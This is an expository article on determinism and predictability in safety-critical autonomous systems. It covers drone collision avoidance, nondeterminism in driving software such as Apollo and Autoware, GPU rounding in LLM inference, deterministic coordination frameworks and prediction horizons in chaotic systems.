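# Determinism and predictability in safety-critical autonomous systems: how much unpredictability is permissible

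## What determinism and predictability mean

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, railway signals, car brakes and the pumps that deliver drugs to hospital patients. Before such a system enters service, its maker usually needs approval from an outside authority. In aviation, this approval is called certification. A body such as the US Federal Aviation Administration examines evidence that a design meets its rules before permitting its use. Such evidence is easiest to gather for a machine that does the same thing every time, because its past test results are still a guide to how it will behave.

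Engineers have automated safety-critical machines for decades. An automated system performs a task that its designers specified in advance, such as an autopilot holding a height and heading. An autonomous system must choose what to do without waiting for a person, often in situations that its designers did not list individually, such as an unexpected aircraft crossing its path. Many real machines fall somewhere between the two.

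As the computer scientist Edward A. Lee described in *Certainty or Intelligence* (2024), engineers and some regulators want certainty about how a safety-critical machine will behave, but the AI techniques that seem necessary in complex surroundings make that certainty hard to achieve. How much unpredictability to permit is therefore a practical question. Engineers and rule-writers often use "deterministic" and "predictable" interchangeably, but the words have different meanings. A system is deterministic if it gives the same output for the same input, and predictable if some observer can say in advance what it will do.

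### Ideal and functional determinism

Neidhoefer, Gibson and colleagues (2007) defined two kinds of determinism in *Determinism and Autonomy in the National Airspace System (NAS)*, a short paper on how drones should behave when sharing ordinary American airspace with airliners and private pilots. A system has ideal determinism if exactly the same inputs and starting conditions always give exactly the same outputs. It has functional determinism if situations that a given observer cannot tell apart lead to behaviour that this observer sees as the same.

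Only functional determinism is defined in terms of an observer. Let u and u′ be two situations, and write u ≈ u′ when the observer cannot tell them apart. Ideal determinism requires only that the machine have a single response to each u. Functional determinism requires that whenever u ≈ u′, the machine's responses to u and u′ also look alike to the observer.

Neidhoefer and colleagues illustrate the gap with a drone that follows a simple rule. If an obstacle's bearing, relative to the drone's nose, is zero degrees or more, the drone turns right. Otherwise it turns left. The drone meets one obstacle at +0.01° and then another at −0.01°, so it turns right and then left. To an observer who can resolve angles only to about 1°, both obstacles appear to be dead ahead, and the drone seems to have responded to the same situation in opposite ways.

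The drone is ideally deterministic. Nothing random happened inside it, and anyone who could measure the bearing finely enough would have predicted both turns correctly. But at a distance of one kilometre, the 0.02° between the two obstacles is a sideways shift of about 35 centimetres, while the observer's 1° is about 17 metres. Gusts, sensor noise and other things that nobody on the scene can track determine which side of the line a real obstacle lands on. This observer can only guess which way the drone will turn, so Neidhoefer and colleagues describe the drone as functionally nondeterministic with respect to that observer.

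Neither property guarantees the other. A drone that always turned right, but with a random wobble of a hundredth of a degree in its path, would fail the ideal test and pass the functional one for any pilot watching it. Always turning right also roughly matches the US flight rule for human pilots who meet head-on, and it removes the switching point at zero degrees. It cannot remove every switching point, because any rule that picks between two distinct manoeuvres based on a continuous measurement has one somewhere. A designer can at most put it where a surprise would matter least.

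The definitions leave open a question of degree. Neidhoefer and colleagues, who also simulated collision avoidance with several vehicles at once, wanted to rule out designs in which small changes in the starting conditions produce large changes in behaviour. They conceded that "small" and "large" are judgements, and expected that someone would eventually have to quantify them.

### Why the two ideas come apart

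After defining ideal determinism, Neidhoefer and colleagues equate it with predictability: "if a system is completely predictable, then we say it is deterministic." That is reasonable for an observer with full knowledge of the machine and its starting conditions, and enough computing power to use that knowledge. But no such observer exists, as they point out a page later when they introduce the functional version of determinism.

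People have long described determinism in terms of prediction. In the early nineteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated determinism with a vast intelligence that knows every force and position in nature and to which "nothing would be uncertain". The philosopher Karl Popper defined scientific determinism as the doctrine that the future state of any closed physical system can be predicted. In *Indeterminism or instability does it matter*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes suspected that confusing determinism with predictability is one reason people believe in determinism.

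Most writers on the subject now distinguish between determinism and predictability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* says that where humans and other finite agents do the predicting, the two are "simply not logically connected at all". In *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics*, the physicists Caprara and Vulpiani (2016) write that determinism concerns how nature behaves, while predictability concerns what people can compute. They prefer Bertrand Russell's definition, on which a system is deterministic when its later state is a function of earlier data, whether or not anyone can obtain the data or evaluate the function.

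One of their examples is an arithmetic rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops anything before the decimal point. Starting from 0.3, the sequence runs 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and so on. The rule is deterministic, but any error in the starting number doubles at each step, so a forecaster who knows the start to within 0.001 cannot tell where the sequence is after ten steps. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten steps.

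A system can also be predictable when its underlying physics is random. Heat makes the electrons in a computer chip move randomly, and no two chips leave the factory with identical defects. Yet, as Lee observed in his 2015 paper *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, chips routinely perform the same logical function billions of times a second, for years, without a mistake.

### Determinism as a property of models

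In *Determinism*, Lee (2021) argued that determinism is a property of models and not of physical systems. By a model, he means any formal description that people use to think about or build a thing, such as an equation of motion, a circuit diagram or a computer program. A model is deterministic if, given a starting state and the inputs, it allows exactly one behaviour. To apply that test, whoever writes the model must first state what counts as an input and what counts as behaviour, because the physical system does not specify either. Defining behaviour also requires defining an observer.

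Stephen Edwards, in *On Determinism*, gives the idea a compact form. Suppose a designer writes a specification s, and the model recognises certain inputs i. Engineers then make choices c in building the thing (which components, how fast), and the surroundings contribute influences e that the model ignores, such as a fluctuating supply voltage. Running the finished system p yields

p(s, c)(i, e) = (d(s, i), b).

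The right-hand side has two parts. The first, d(s, i), is the output that the model recognises, and it depends only on the specification and the recognised inputs. The second, b, is everything else that happens, and it may vary freely. For a logic circuit, d(s, i) is the pattern of ones and zeros that comes out, while b includes the exact voltages and the delay through each gate. A logic designer can therefore be right to call the circuit deterministic even though a colleague who cares about nanoseconds is right to call it nondeterministic. Edwards similarly points out that a program that reads the time of day counts as deterministic only if its inputs include the current time and fine details of how fast the program runs.

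The drone with the knife-edge fits this scheme. If the model's input is the exact bearing, each input has one outcome, but if the input is the bearing to the nearest degree, "0°" has two possible outcomes. Functional determinism is then determinism in the coarser model, which contains only what a particular observer can distinguish.

Lee's 2015 paper uses commercial aircraft to show that a deterministic model can leave out something that matters. Programs written in C don't specify how long each step takes, so two different processors can both execute an airliner's flight-control software correctly and still move the control surfaces at slightly different moments, which changes how the aircraft flies. Manufacturers therefore have to certify the program running on a particular chip, not just the program. According to Lee, this leads companies such as Boeing and Airbus to stockpile enough microprocessors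 for a whole production run, which he puts at perhaps 50 years.

Some hold that determinism is a property only of models. Caprara and Vulpiani treat it as a property of the system itself, regardless of what anyone knows or writes down about it. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023), a safety engineering paper, takes a third position, that determinism belongs to the model "and not only to the system itself".

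For certification, Lee's position in this dispute is stronger, for a reason that Caprara and Vulpiani themselves give. No test programme can establish that the world is deterministic. They cite the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who noted in 1873 that exactly the same circumstances never occur twice, so nobody can check that they always lead to the same result. They also recount a thought experiment by Nico van Kampen, in which events in one world are not determined and a second world copies each of them a million years later. The second world follows a strict rule, but its inhabitants have exactly the same experiences as those in the first, so they could never find out which kind of world they live in. Engineers can, however, test whether a machine keeps matching a stated model. In *Resurrecting Laplace's Demon*, Lee (2016) therefore recast the engineering question as whether we can build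 systems whose behaviour matches a deterministic model with high probability.

If determinism depends on what the model includes, as Lee holds, a manufacturer can make almost any product "deterministic" by leaving the erratic parts out of the list of outputs. A claim that a system is deterministic is therefore of little use unless it specifies the inputs, the outputs and the observer.

### Predictability and its two forms

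Whether a system is predictable depends on the observer, the information the observer has, the precision the forecast must reach, and the horizon, meaning how far ahead the forecast must hold. For example, a controller with radar and a flight plan may be able to predict a drone's position to within 100 metres half a minute ahead, while a pedestrian underneath it who has neither probably cannot.

Forecasts also come in two forms. Let x(t) stand for the state of the system at time t, for instance its position and speed. Exact trajectory prediction means naming the one path x(t) that the system will follow, from now until some horizon T. Bounded predictability means naming a set of states S(t) for each moment, such that

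P( x(t) ∈ S(t) ) ≥ 1 − ε for every t from 0 to T.

At each moment the system is inside S(t) with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is the permitted chance of being wrong, and the forecaster makes no claim about where in S(t) it is. In practice even an "exact" forecast has a tolerance, which turns the single path into a thin tube, so there is no sharp boundary between the two forms. They can still differ greatly. In the doubling game above, the path can no longer be predicted after ten steps, but the number always stays between 0 and 1.

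That bound is certain but nearly useless, because it rules out nothing of interest. A bound is useful when S(t) is small enough to stay clear of whatever the system must not touch. If a forecaster can show that a drone will remain inside a corridor and that the corridor contains no other aircraft, the drone's exact path through the corridor does not affect the collision risk.

The formula above applies ε to each moment separately. If a flight has a thousand moments and the drone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being outside S(t) at each of them, it could still leave its corridor once on every flight. A regulator who cares about whole flights has to require the stronger condition that x(t) stay inside S(t) at all times up to T with probability 1 − ε.

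The kind of probability also matters. Lee's 2015 paper distinguishes nondeterminism, which is about what is possible, from probability, which is about what is likely. A model that allows several outcomes without saying how likely they are gives no value for ε. Frequentists interpret ε as the share of many repeated trials in which the forecast fails, while Bayesians interpret it as a measure of the modeller's own uncertainty. The frequentist interpretation suits car accidents, because there are millions of trips to count, but only the Bayesian one makes much sense for a spacecraft landing on an asteroid, where there are no repeated trials.

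A deadline is a simple example of a bound. If a program must respond to a signal within 42 milliseconds, the set S is every response time from 0 to 42 milliseconds, and a program that always responds within that range meets the requirement even if its response times vary. Lee is unenthusiastic about such deadlines because they allow so many "correct" behaviours that a deterministic model of the whole machine becomes nearly impossible. In one of his examples, task A must switch a motor on within 21 milliseconds and task B must switch it off within 42. Both tasks can meet their deadlines even if B finishes first and the motor is left running, because the deadlines limit when each task finishes but don't ensure that A finishes before B.

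### Four machines

Determinism and predictability are separate properties, so a machine can have both, only one, or neither. Each cell of the table gives a machine, along with the observer and the question used to classify it.

| | Predictable | Not predictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterministic** | A drone that turns right for every obstacle ahead. A nearby pilot asks which way it will turn. | A drone that turns right for an obstacle at +0.01° and left for one at −0.01°. An observer who can resolve only 1° asks which way it will turn. |
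| **Not deterministic** | A flight computer that shares its processor among several tasks and answers a sensor at varying moments, always within 42 milliseconds. An engineer asks whether the answer will arrive in time. | A drone that picks left or right from electrical noise, as if by a coin toss. A nearby pilot asks which way it will turn. |

Whether a machine is predictable depends on the question, so a different question can move it to the other column. The flight computer stops being predictable if the engineer wants to know the exact millisecond of its response, and the coin-tossing drone becomes predictable if the pilot only wants to know whether it will turn at all. A machine can also change rows, for Lee's reason. If a model of the flight computer included the state of every competing task among its inputs, the model might allow only one response time.

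Certification can go wrong in the two mixed cells, where a system is deterministic or predictable but not both. A regulator who demanded ideal determinism, hoping to get predictability, would reject the flight computer, which does what its users need, and accept the drone, whose behavior can change sharply with a tiny change in input.

### Predictable does not mean safe

A drone that always turned left to avoid oncoming aircraft would be as predictable as one that always turned right. In American airspace it would also be dangerous, because an oncoming pilot following the rules would turn right, into its path. Predictability would help pilots who knew how the drone behaved, since they could allow for it, but the drone would still endanger anyone who didn't know.

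A system can also be safe without being predictable. Neidhoefer and colleagues describe a drone that swerves left into the path of an oncoming aircraft, then swerves right and misses it, leaving the other aircraft's pilot baffled. They argue that even if two systems avoid collisions equally well, there may be good reasons to prefer the consistent one.

Nondeterminism can make it hard to show that a system is safe, but it does not prove that the system is dangerous. After reports of Toyota cars accelerating unintentionally, investigators criticised the design of the company's software, in which several threads shared variables without protection. The same inputs could lead to too many different "correct" behaviours to test, which made it hard to show that the cars were safe. Lee's 2015 paper reports that the criticism was severe, but that there was no conclusive evidence that the software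 had caused a single incident.

Reliability is the ability to do a required job under stated conditions for a stated time. A system can be predictable without being reliable. For example, a drug pump that has seized up is entirely predictable but delivers no drug.

Explainability, or how well people can give an understandable reason for what a machine did, also varies independently. The coin-tossing drone is easy to explain even though nobody can predict its next turn. With a large neural network, the reverse is often true. An engineer with a copy of the trained network can run it on a given image to find out in advance how the original will classify it, without being able to say why.

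In some settings, predictability is a defect. Neidhoefer and colleagues mention a drone in a war zone, where the adversaries trying to shoot it down would benefit most from predicting its behavior.

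## Why identical inputs can give different outputs

An autonomous vehicle's software can produce different driving commands when it is run twice on the same recorded sensor data. Other things vary between runs, such as how long each program takes, which message arrives first, and the order in which a processor adds numbers. In Edwards's scheme, these are influences that the model ignores, and the software is nondeterministic because they still affect its output.

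### One laser scan, from sensor to steering

Apollo is open-source driving software that the Chinese company Baidu develops and uses in robotaxis. *Main Sources of Variability and Non-Determinism in AD Software* (Alcon, Brando and colleagues, *Real-Time Systems*, 2023) examines where repeated runs of Apollo can diverge.

A LiDAR scans the car's surroundings, measuring distances with laser pulses. Apollo's Perception module uses a neural network to detect obstacles in the scan and combines them with obstacles found by the cameras and radars. The Prediction module estimates where each obstacle will go, Planning chooses a path for the car, and Control turns that path into steering, braking and acceleration commands. A last module sends the commands to the vehicle's hardware.

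The modules run at the same time and exchange messages over named channels. Each channel has a small buffer, and when it is full, a new message replaces the oldest. Planning starts when a message arrives on one critical channel and takes the latest message from each of its other channels. If Prediction finishes a few milliseconds late, Planning may combine a different set of messages or fail to read one.

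Small delays arise partly because the operating system usually has more threads (sequences of instructions that run side by side) than processor cores to run them on. Interrupts and background tasks unrelated to driving affect which thread runs next. Cores also share caches and memory, so a program slows down when programs on other cores are fetching a lot of data. Aviation guidance on multicore processors addresses this problem. A busy street also takes longer to process than an empty one, but that can't explain timing differences between replays of the same recording.

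Thread scheduling can change a result even when no data goes missing. *Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR* (Menard, Goens and colleagues, 2019) describes a toy program in which one component asks another to set a number, add to it and report the total. The program can print any of four different values, though a programmer reading the code would expect 3, because the receiving component handles each request in a separate thread and the operating system may run those threads in any order.

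Alcon and colleagues trace the variation mainly to what surrounds the neural network: the code that loops over however many objects the network has found, the operating system, the shared hardware and the message passing. A frozen model, whose parameters no longer change, mostly multiplies matrices, and they describe this work as quite deterministic in time. Multiplying matrices of a given size takes the same number of steps whatever the picture shows, although some processors save a little time by skipping multiplications by zero.

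### A thousand replays of one drive

To measure the effect, Alcon and colleagues recorded 35 seconds of simulated driving in which the car passed through two junctions and met about 20 other vehicles. They replayed the recording through Apollo 1,000 times on a desktop computer, from the same starting state and with no other application running. The step that picks obstacles out of LiDAR scans processed between 512 and 535 messages per run, with about 90% of runs between 528 and 532. The planning step executed between 525 and 531 times in every run except one, in which it executed 511 times.

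In one of the runs, the LiDAR step lost two messages because it fell behind. It took unusually long to process message 106, so it started late on message 107, which also took a long time. By the time it finished, message 109 had replaced 108 in the one-message buffer, and 110 had replaced 109. The step lost no more messages for a while afterwards, but it was working on older data than before.

Ordinary timing measurements would not have revealed this, because Planning's total computing time was well within the normal range in the run where it processed only 511 messages. Alcon and colleagues therefore want engineers to track how messages move through the chain, as well as how long each module takes.

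Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *DeFT* that Apollo's planning module is deterministic on its own, since it gives identical output for identical input. Yet when they simulated one scene 20 times, the car stopped safely behind a waiting vehicle in 16 runs, while in others it turned left from a lane meant for going straight and hit that vehicle. The planner had received different combinations of messages. In 187 of 6,158 simulated scenarios, or about 3%, a collision occurred in some repeats but not in others. A deterministic module therefore doesn't make the whole car deterministic, because the timing of the other modules determines what that module receives.

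### Messages in the wrong order

Autoware, another open-source driving package, runs on ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), a widely used framework whose programs also communicate through named channels. In *Xronos*, Bateni, Lohstroh and colleagues (2022) tested whether Autoware's planner received messages in the order in which a simulated car had sent them. The car reported that it was in drive, then moving forwards, then in reverse, and finally moving backwards. Gear and speed travel on separate channels, and ROS 2 keeps messages in order only within a channel. The planner sometimes received the backward speed before the change of gear, so the car seemed to be rolling backwards in drive.

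Bateni and colleagues ran each version of the test 300,000 times. Without unusual load on the system, a check for this contradiction passed 99.8% of the time, so a developer who ran the check 100 times would have about an 80% chance of never seeing it fail. A developer who did see it fail would have to choose between treating the contradiction as a real fault, which would cause false alarms, and ignoring it, which would mean missing a car that really was rolling backwards in drive.

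Teper, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca*, found that message order also varied between runs in a benchmark that imitates Autoware. The benchmark's planner receives six streams of messages, which form 15 pairs. For 12 of those pairs, the percentage of times one stream came first changed by more than ten points between runs. For three pairs, the usual order reversed completely.

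### The brake assistant

AUTOSAR, a consortium that writes software standards for cars, supplies a demonstration brake assistant for its newer standard, the Adaptive Platform. Video frames pass along a chain of components. One finds the lane, the next detects vehicles in it and estimates their distance, and the last decides whether to brake. Each component wakes every 50 milliseconds and reads an input buffer that holds a single item. If the buffer is empty, the component does nothing until it next wakes. If a new item arrives before the old one is read, the old one is lost.

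Menard and colleagues ran the assistant 20 times on two small computers that AUTOSAR officially supports, with 100,000 frames in each run. They counted an error whenever a component dropped an item or the software paired a frame with lane information from a different frame. The error rate ranged from 0.018% to 22.25% across the runs and averaged 5.60%.

The same software ran on the same hardware each time, but the error rate appeared to depend strongly on the offsets between the components' 50-millisecond cycles. Those offsets depended on exactly when each component had started, so a long test after one start-up might not predict the error rate after the next. AUTOSAR did not design the demonstration for real cars, so the 5.60% error rate is not an estimate of how often production brakes fail.

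### Why the order of addition matters

Even if every message arrived on time, two runs could still produce slightly different numbers. In double precision, a standard computer format for decimals, a number has 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. The computer rounds after every addition, so the grouping of a sum can affect its last digit:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

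Each of these answers is repeatable as long as the computer keeps to the same order. On a graphics processor (GPU), the order can vary because the chip splits a long sum among many threads, and some operations add each partial result to the total as soon as it is ready. The order then depends on which thread finishes first. *Kernel Contracts* (2026), a paper on checking such calculations, cites tests on Nvidia's H100 chip in which two common operations varied between runs by up to about 3 and 5 millionths. It also notes that a different type of chip from Groq can avoid the variation in hardware.

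Large language models (LLMs) have a further source of variation. A server usually processes requests from several users together, in a batch. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is and can affect how the GPU groups its additions, which can change the rounding in each user's answer.

### When a rounding difference changes a decision

A difference of a few millionths usually disappears. Suppose every later step at least halves the gap between two runs, as a stable steering controller might by correcting part of the remaining error each time. After ten steps, the gap is less than a thousandth of its original size. In mathematics, a contraction is a step that always brings two values closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Edwards describes how computer scientists use contractions to prove that some models are deterministic.

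Choosing between categories can also remove the difference, because Apollo's classifiers output only the category with the highest score. If "pedestrian" scores 0.91 and "cyclist" 0.06, a change of five millionths has no effect. But if the scores are 0.480001 and 0.479999, the same change can switch the output from "pedestrian" to "cyclist", and different code will then handle the object. Similarly, a tiny change near zero degrees could determine whether the drone turned left or right.

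A single LLM answer contains many points where a tiny rounding difference can change the result. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. At a setting called temperature zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so it makes no deliberate random choices. But if rounding changes which of two nearly tied tokens scores highest, the rest of the answer continues from different text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that temperature zero, fixed random seeds and processing one request at a time do not guarantee identical outputs, even when combined.

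*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared models under 12 hardware and software configurations, with the models always picking the most likely token. *Kernel Contracts* gives the resulting variation in accuracy as 9.15%. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) tested diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage instead of writing it from left to right. In its tests, changing the numerical precision, GPU type or batch size changed individual answers but had almost no effect on total accuracy. If a model on a vehicle behaved like this, its average score would look stable even as it made errors in different situations.

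*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that when an LLM is one part of a controlled process, its runs can differ, but only in properties that do not affect the process. This is close to functional determinism, with the rest of the process as the observer. Two differently worded instructions to stop a conveyor belt would be equivalent, but "stop" and "slow down" would not.

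### Deliberate random sampling

Some systems also use random numbers by design, because randomness can improve their performance. Vision-language-action models, for example, turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Some of them use diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a movement. Because the noise can differ each time, the same images and instruction can lead to different movements.

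*Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ran the same experiment ten times with the robot model GR00T-N1.5, keeping the simulated surroundings identical. The model's success rate still varied noticeably between repetitions.

Results on physical robots are harder to interpret. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a low-cost robot arm running a model called Diffusion Policy succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts. When the experimenters tested the same trained model six days later, it succeeded in 2 of 10. They used the same ten object placements but could not make every physical condition identical. With so few attempts, luck alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in 14, so this pair of tests is weak evidence by itself that the success rate changed.

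Apollo's networks do not sample at random, but Alcon and colleagues argue that safer networks might. A network that draws some of its parameters from a range of plausible values can indicate how uncertain its classification of an object is. Apollo's classifiers discard that information by outputting only the top category. Alcon and colleagues consider modeling this uncertainty essential, even though it adds variation in timing.

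### Fixing when things happen

The oldest remedies for timing problems make decisions before the system runs. In time-triggered execution, designers write a timetable that gives each task a starting time and each message a slot, all measured against a shared clock. The timetable must fix the offsets between components as well as the intervals at which they wake, as the brake assistant shows. Fixed slots add delay, because data that just misses its slot has to wait for the next one. They also often leave the processor idle, because each slot must be long enough for the slowest possible run of its task.

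Logical execution time gives the operating system more freedom over when to run a task. The task reads its inputs at the start of a set interval, releases its output at the end, and can run at any moment in between. In Lee's motor example, if task A's "on" always takes effect at 21 milliseconds and task B's "off" at 42, "off" can no longer take effect before "on" and leave the motor running. But A's output always takes the full 21 milliseconds, even when A needs only two. AUTOSAR's older standard supports this method, but Menard and colleagues consider it hard to apply to the Adaptive Platform, whose components react to events and find one another while the system is running.

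### Ordering messages by logical time

Programs can run side by side and still be deterministic. Edwards recounts a proof of this by the computer scientist Gilles Kahn for programs that communicate only through queues. If each program waits for the next item on a particular queue, instead of taking whatever arrives first, the contents of every queue are the same however the computer schedules the programs. But a program may wait forever for an item that never comes.

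In Lingua Franca, a language for coordinating programs written in other languages, each component handles messages in timestamp order, and a fixed rule settles ties. A sensor reading receives a timestamp when it enters the system, and messages that result from it carry that timestamp plus any delay the designer specified.

A component must also know when it is safe to proceed, since an earlier message might still be on its way. Menard and colleagues applied the same approach to the brake assistant. A component handles a message with timestamp t only at time

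t + D + L + E,

where D is the time allowed for the sender to finish its work, L is the longest time the network should take and E is the largest expected difference between the computers' clocks. They allowed 5 milliseconds for receiving a frame, 25 for finding the lane, 25 for detecting vehicles and 5 for the braking decision, plus 5 for each message between them. The clock error was zero, because these components shared a computer. By those figures, the brake signal is due no later than 75 milliseconds after the frame arrives.

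With these changes, the brake assistant ran correctly and deterministically on the same hardware. If a component or the network exceeds its allowance, the software detects an error instead of silently losing a frame. Designers can shorten the allowances to get faster responses, but this causes more errors, though they remain visible. AUTOSAR had offered a partial remedy, the "deterministic client", which controlled the threads inside one component but not the messages between components. According to *An Investigation of the AUTOSAR Adaptive Platform from an Industry Perspective* (2026), later versions of the standard dropped the requirements for this client.

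Teper and colleagues measured how this kind of ordering affects delay by running the Autoware benchmark 20 times, for a minute each time, under ordinary ROS 2 and again under Lingua Franca. The table shows the delays from the LiDAR to the control signal.

| | Ordinary ROS 2 | Lingua Franca |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of streams whose order shifted noticeably between runs | 12 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Average delay in each run, after start-up | 2.8 to 87.4 ms | 100.8 to 100.9 ms |
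| Longest delay, after start-up | 101.8 ms | 102.1 ms |
| Longest delay, including start-up | 1,455.1 ms | 102.1 ms |

Lingua Franca made the average delay longer but left the worst case after start-up almost unchanged. Most of the delay comes from two timers in the benchmark, each with a 100-millisecond cycle. Under ROS 2, the offset between them differs from run to run. Lingua Franca starts them together, so data from the first always waits almost a full cycle for the second. A designer could presumably reduce the wait by starting the second timer slightly later. The benchmark replaces real driving calculations with small, fixed amounts of arithmetic, so it is a better test of coordination than of a working car.

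When a network slows down, a designer must choose between waiting for complete data and acting on what has arrived. Bateni and colleagues suggest that an emergency brake should act immediately, while a car about to enter a junction should wait. Their Xronos system, which extends Lingua Franca across several computers, allows either choice. A central coordinator that always waits produced no ordering errors in 300,000 tests of the gear example, but made Autoware's responses much slower. A decentralised version, which relies on messages arriving within a set time, added less delay and produced no errors as long as the messages were at least a millisecond apart.

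Determinism doesn't have to make software slower. *High-Performance Deterministic Concurrency using Lingua Franca* (2023) compared Lingua Franca with two popular frameworks, Akka and CAF, on a single machine with 20 threads. On average, Lingua Franca was 1.85 times as fast as Akka and 1.42 times as fast as CAF, although the comparison with Akka is rough because it uses a different programming language. Determinism can, however, slow communication between separate programs. In some of Bateni and colleagues' tests, connections that ignored timestamps carried up to seven times as much data as those that kept messages in order.

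### Making arithmetic and sampling repeatable

Putting messages in a fixed order does not determine the order in which a GPU adds numbers. To handle varying batches, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, used batch-invariant kernels, which are small GPU programs that give the same result for a request whatever the batch size. *DiFR* notes that this makes results identical only while the model, software and type of device stay the same.

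Batch-invariant kernels can be slow. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a server handling 11 requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. All 11 had to go through the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the faster kernels and pads the batches to control the shape of the work that reaches the GPU. It produced repeatable answers with 15% to 324% higher throughput than batch-invariant kernels. A robot with its own processor may avoid the variation caused by sharing one with other people's requests, but it can still get different sums when threads finish in a different order.

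Deliberate randomness is easier to make repeatable. Computers usually generate "random" numbers by calculating a sequence from a starting number, called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Fixing the seed takes almost no time, but engineers have to do so for every source of random numbers. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), for example, the seed for each run controls how the simulator resets, the order of the tasks and any random sampling by the robot model.

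A fixed seed has no effect on rounding or message timing. When *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) reran a published robot model with its official seeds, the scores on three tasks differed from the published ones by more than 27%. The paper names the simulator as the suspected cause, and *GPUSimBench* (2026) confirms that some simulators vary between runs. Exact repetition is still possible. In *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), a robot model called X-VLA produced bit-for-bit identical runs in all eight repeat checks.

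The seed can also affect the result. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* found that GR00T-N1.5 had different success rates with different fixed seeds. If engineers test a robot with one seed but use new ones in service, it may make movements that never occurred in the test.

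## Why deterministic systems can still be unpredictable

An observer may be unable to forecast a vehicle's path even if engineers have fixed the timing, the arithmetic and the random seeds so that identical inputs always produce identical outputs. Nobody can measure the vehicle's position and surroundings exactly, and in some systems a tiny measurement error grows into a large error in the forecast.

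### Five vehicles and one crossing point

Neidhoefer and colleagues demonstrated this by simulating five identical vehicles that started in a symmetrical arrangement. Four of them had to reach goals on the far side of a central point where their paths would cross. The researchers ran the simulation four times with the same settings, adding only slight noise to the starting positions.

At the start, neither a pilot in one of the vehicles nor an air traffic controller could have told the four runs apart, and the early movements were fairly predictable. But as the vehicles approached one another, their manoeuvres differed drastically between runs. A pilot who had been in the same situation dozens of times would still not know whether the other vehicles would fly over, under or around.

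The vehicles avoided each other using potential fields, a popular guidance method. The goal exerts an imaginary pull on the vehicle, and each obstacle exerts an imaginary push that is stronger at close range. Software adds up these forces, and the vehicle moves in the resulting direction. The same calculation applies at any position, so the designer doesn't have to list situations in advance.

A vehicle's path becomes hard to predict where the forces on it balance. When a vehicle heads straight for an obstacle with its goal directly behind the obstacle, the goal's pull points forwards and the obstacle's push points backwards, so neither turns the vehicle. If the vehicle starts a centimetre to the right of the line through the obstacle and the goal, the push also points slightly to the right. This moves the vehicle further right, where the sideways push is stronger. A vehicle that starts a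 centimetre to the left swerves left for the same reason. The line has much the same effect as the rule that switches at zero degrees in the ±0.01° example, although the designer never wrote such a rule. With five vehicles, each swerve also changes the pushes on the other four.

Neidhoefer and colleagues then simulated a similar encounter using a guidance system that follows the pass-on-the-right rule for human pilots. The paths were repeatable even with what they call significant noise in the starting positions. Because the rule fixes the passing side before the vehicles meet, a small shift in starting position changes the path only slightly. The researchers do not give the size of the noise in either simulation, so the comparison does not show how much noise the rule-following system could tolerate.

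They also tested such a system on a real drone, which had to get past a simulated aircraft hovering in its way. They chose settings to send the drone behind, above, or in front of the aircraft, or along one of two routes in between, and each of the five flights took the chosen route. This is good evidence that a designer can control the manoeuvre, but weaker evidence that the manoeuvre is repeatable, because each flight used different settings and the obstacle never moved.

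### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Close to a balance line, the sideways push is roughly proportional to the vehicle's distance from the line. A gap between two possible paths therefore grows by about the same percentage every second. If the forecaster's initial error is δ and errors grow at a rate λ, the error after t seconds is δe^(λt). The forecast is useful until this reaches Δ, the largest error that its user can tolerate. Solving for that moment gives the prediction horizon:

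T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, a review of forecasting in physical systems, use this formula for chaotic systems, in which small errors keep growing exponentially. Mathematicians call λ the Lyapunov exponent, after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov.

Suppose λ is 0.5 per second, so errors grow by about 65% each second. If an observer knows a drone's position to within 0.1 metres and can tolerate an error of 10 metres, the horizon is 2 × ln(100), or about 9.2 seconds. A sensor ten times as precise adds only 2 × ln(10), or about 4.6 seconds. The table shows the horizon for other initial errors, and for a drone whose errors grow half as fast.

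| Initial error δ | Horizon if λ = 0.5 per second | Horizon if λ = 0.25 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 4.6 s | 9.2 s |
| 0.1 m | 9.2 s | 18.4 s |
| 0.01 m | 13.8 s | 27.6 s |
| 0.001 m | 18.4 s | 36.8 s |

To double the 9.2-second horizon through measurement alone, the observer would have to know the drone's position to within a millimetre. Halving λ would also double the horizon, with the original sensor. A designer who wants longer forecasts may therefore gain more by changing how the vehicle steers than by buying better instruments. Relaxing the tolerance from 10 metres to 100 adds only 4.6 seconds, the same as making the sensor ten times more precise.

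### When the formula fails

The formula applies only when λ is positive. If λ is negative, errors shrink, and the initial error doesn't limit how far ahead the system can be forecast. Even when λ is positive, it is the average rate at which extremely small errors grow over the long run, while real forecasts cover limited periods and start with errors of noticeable size.

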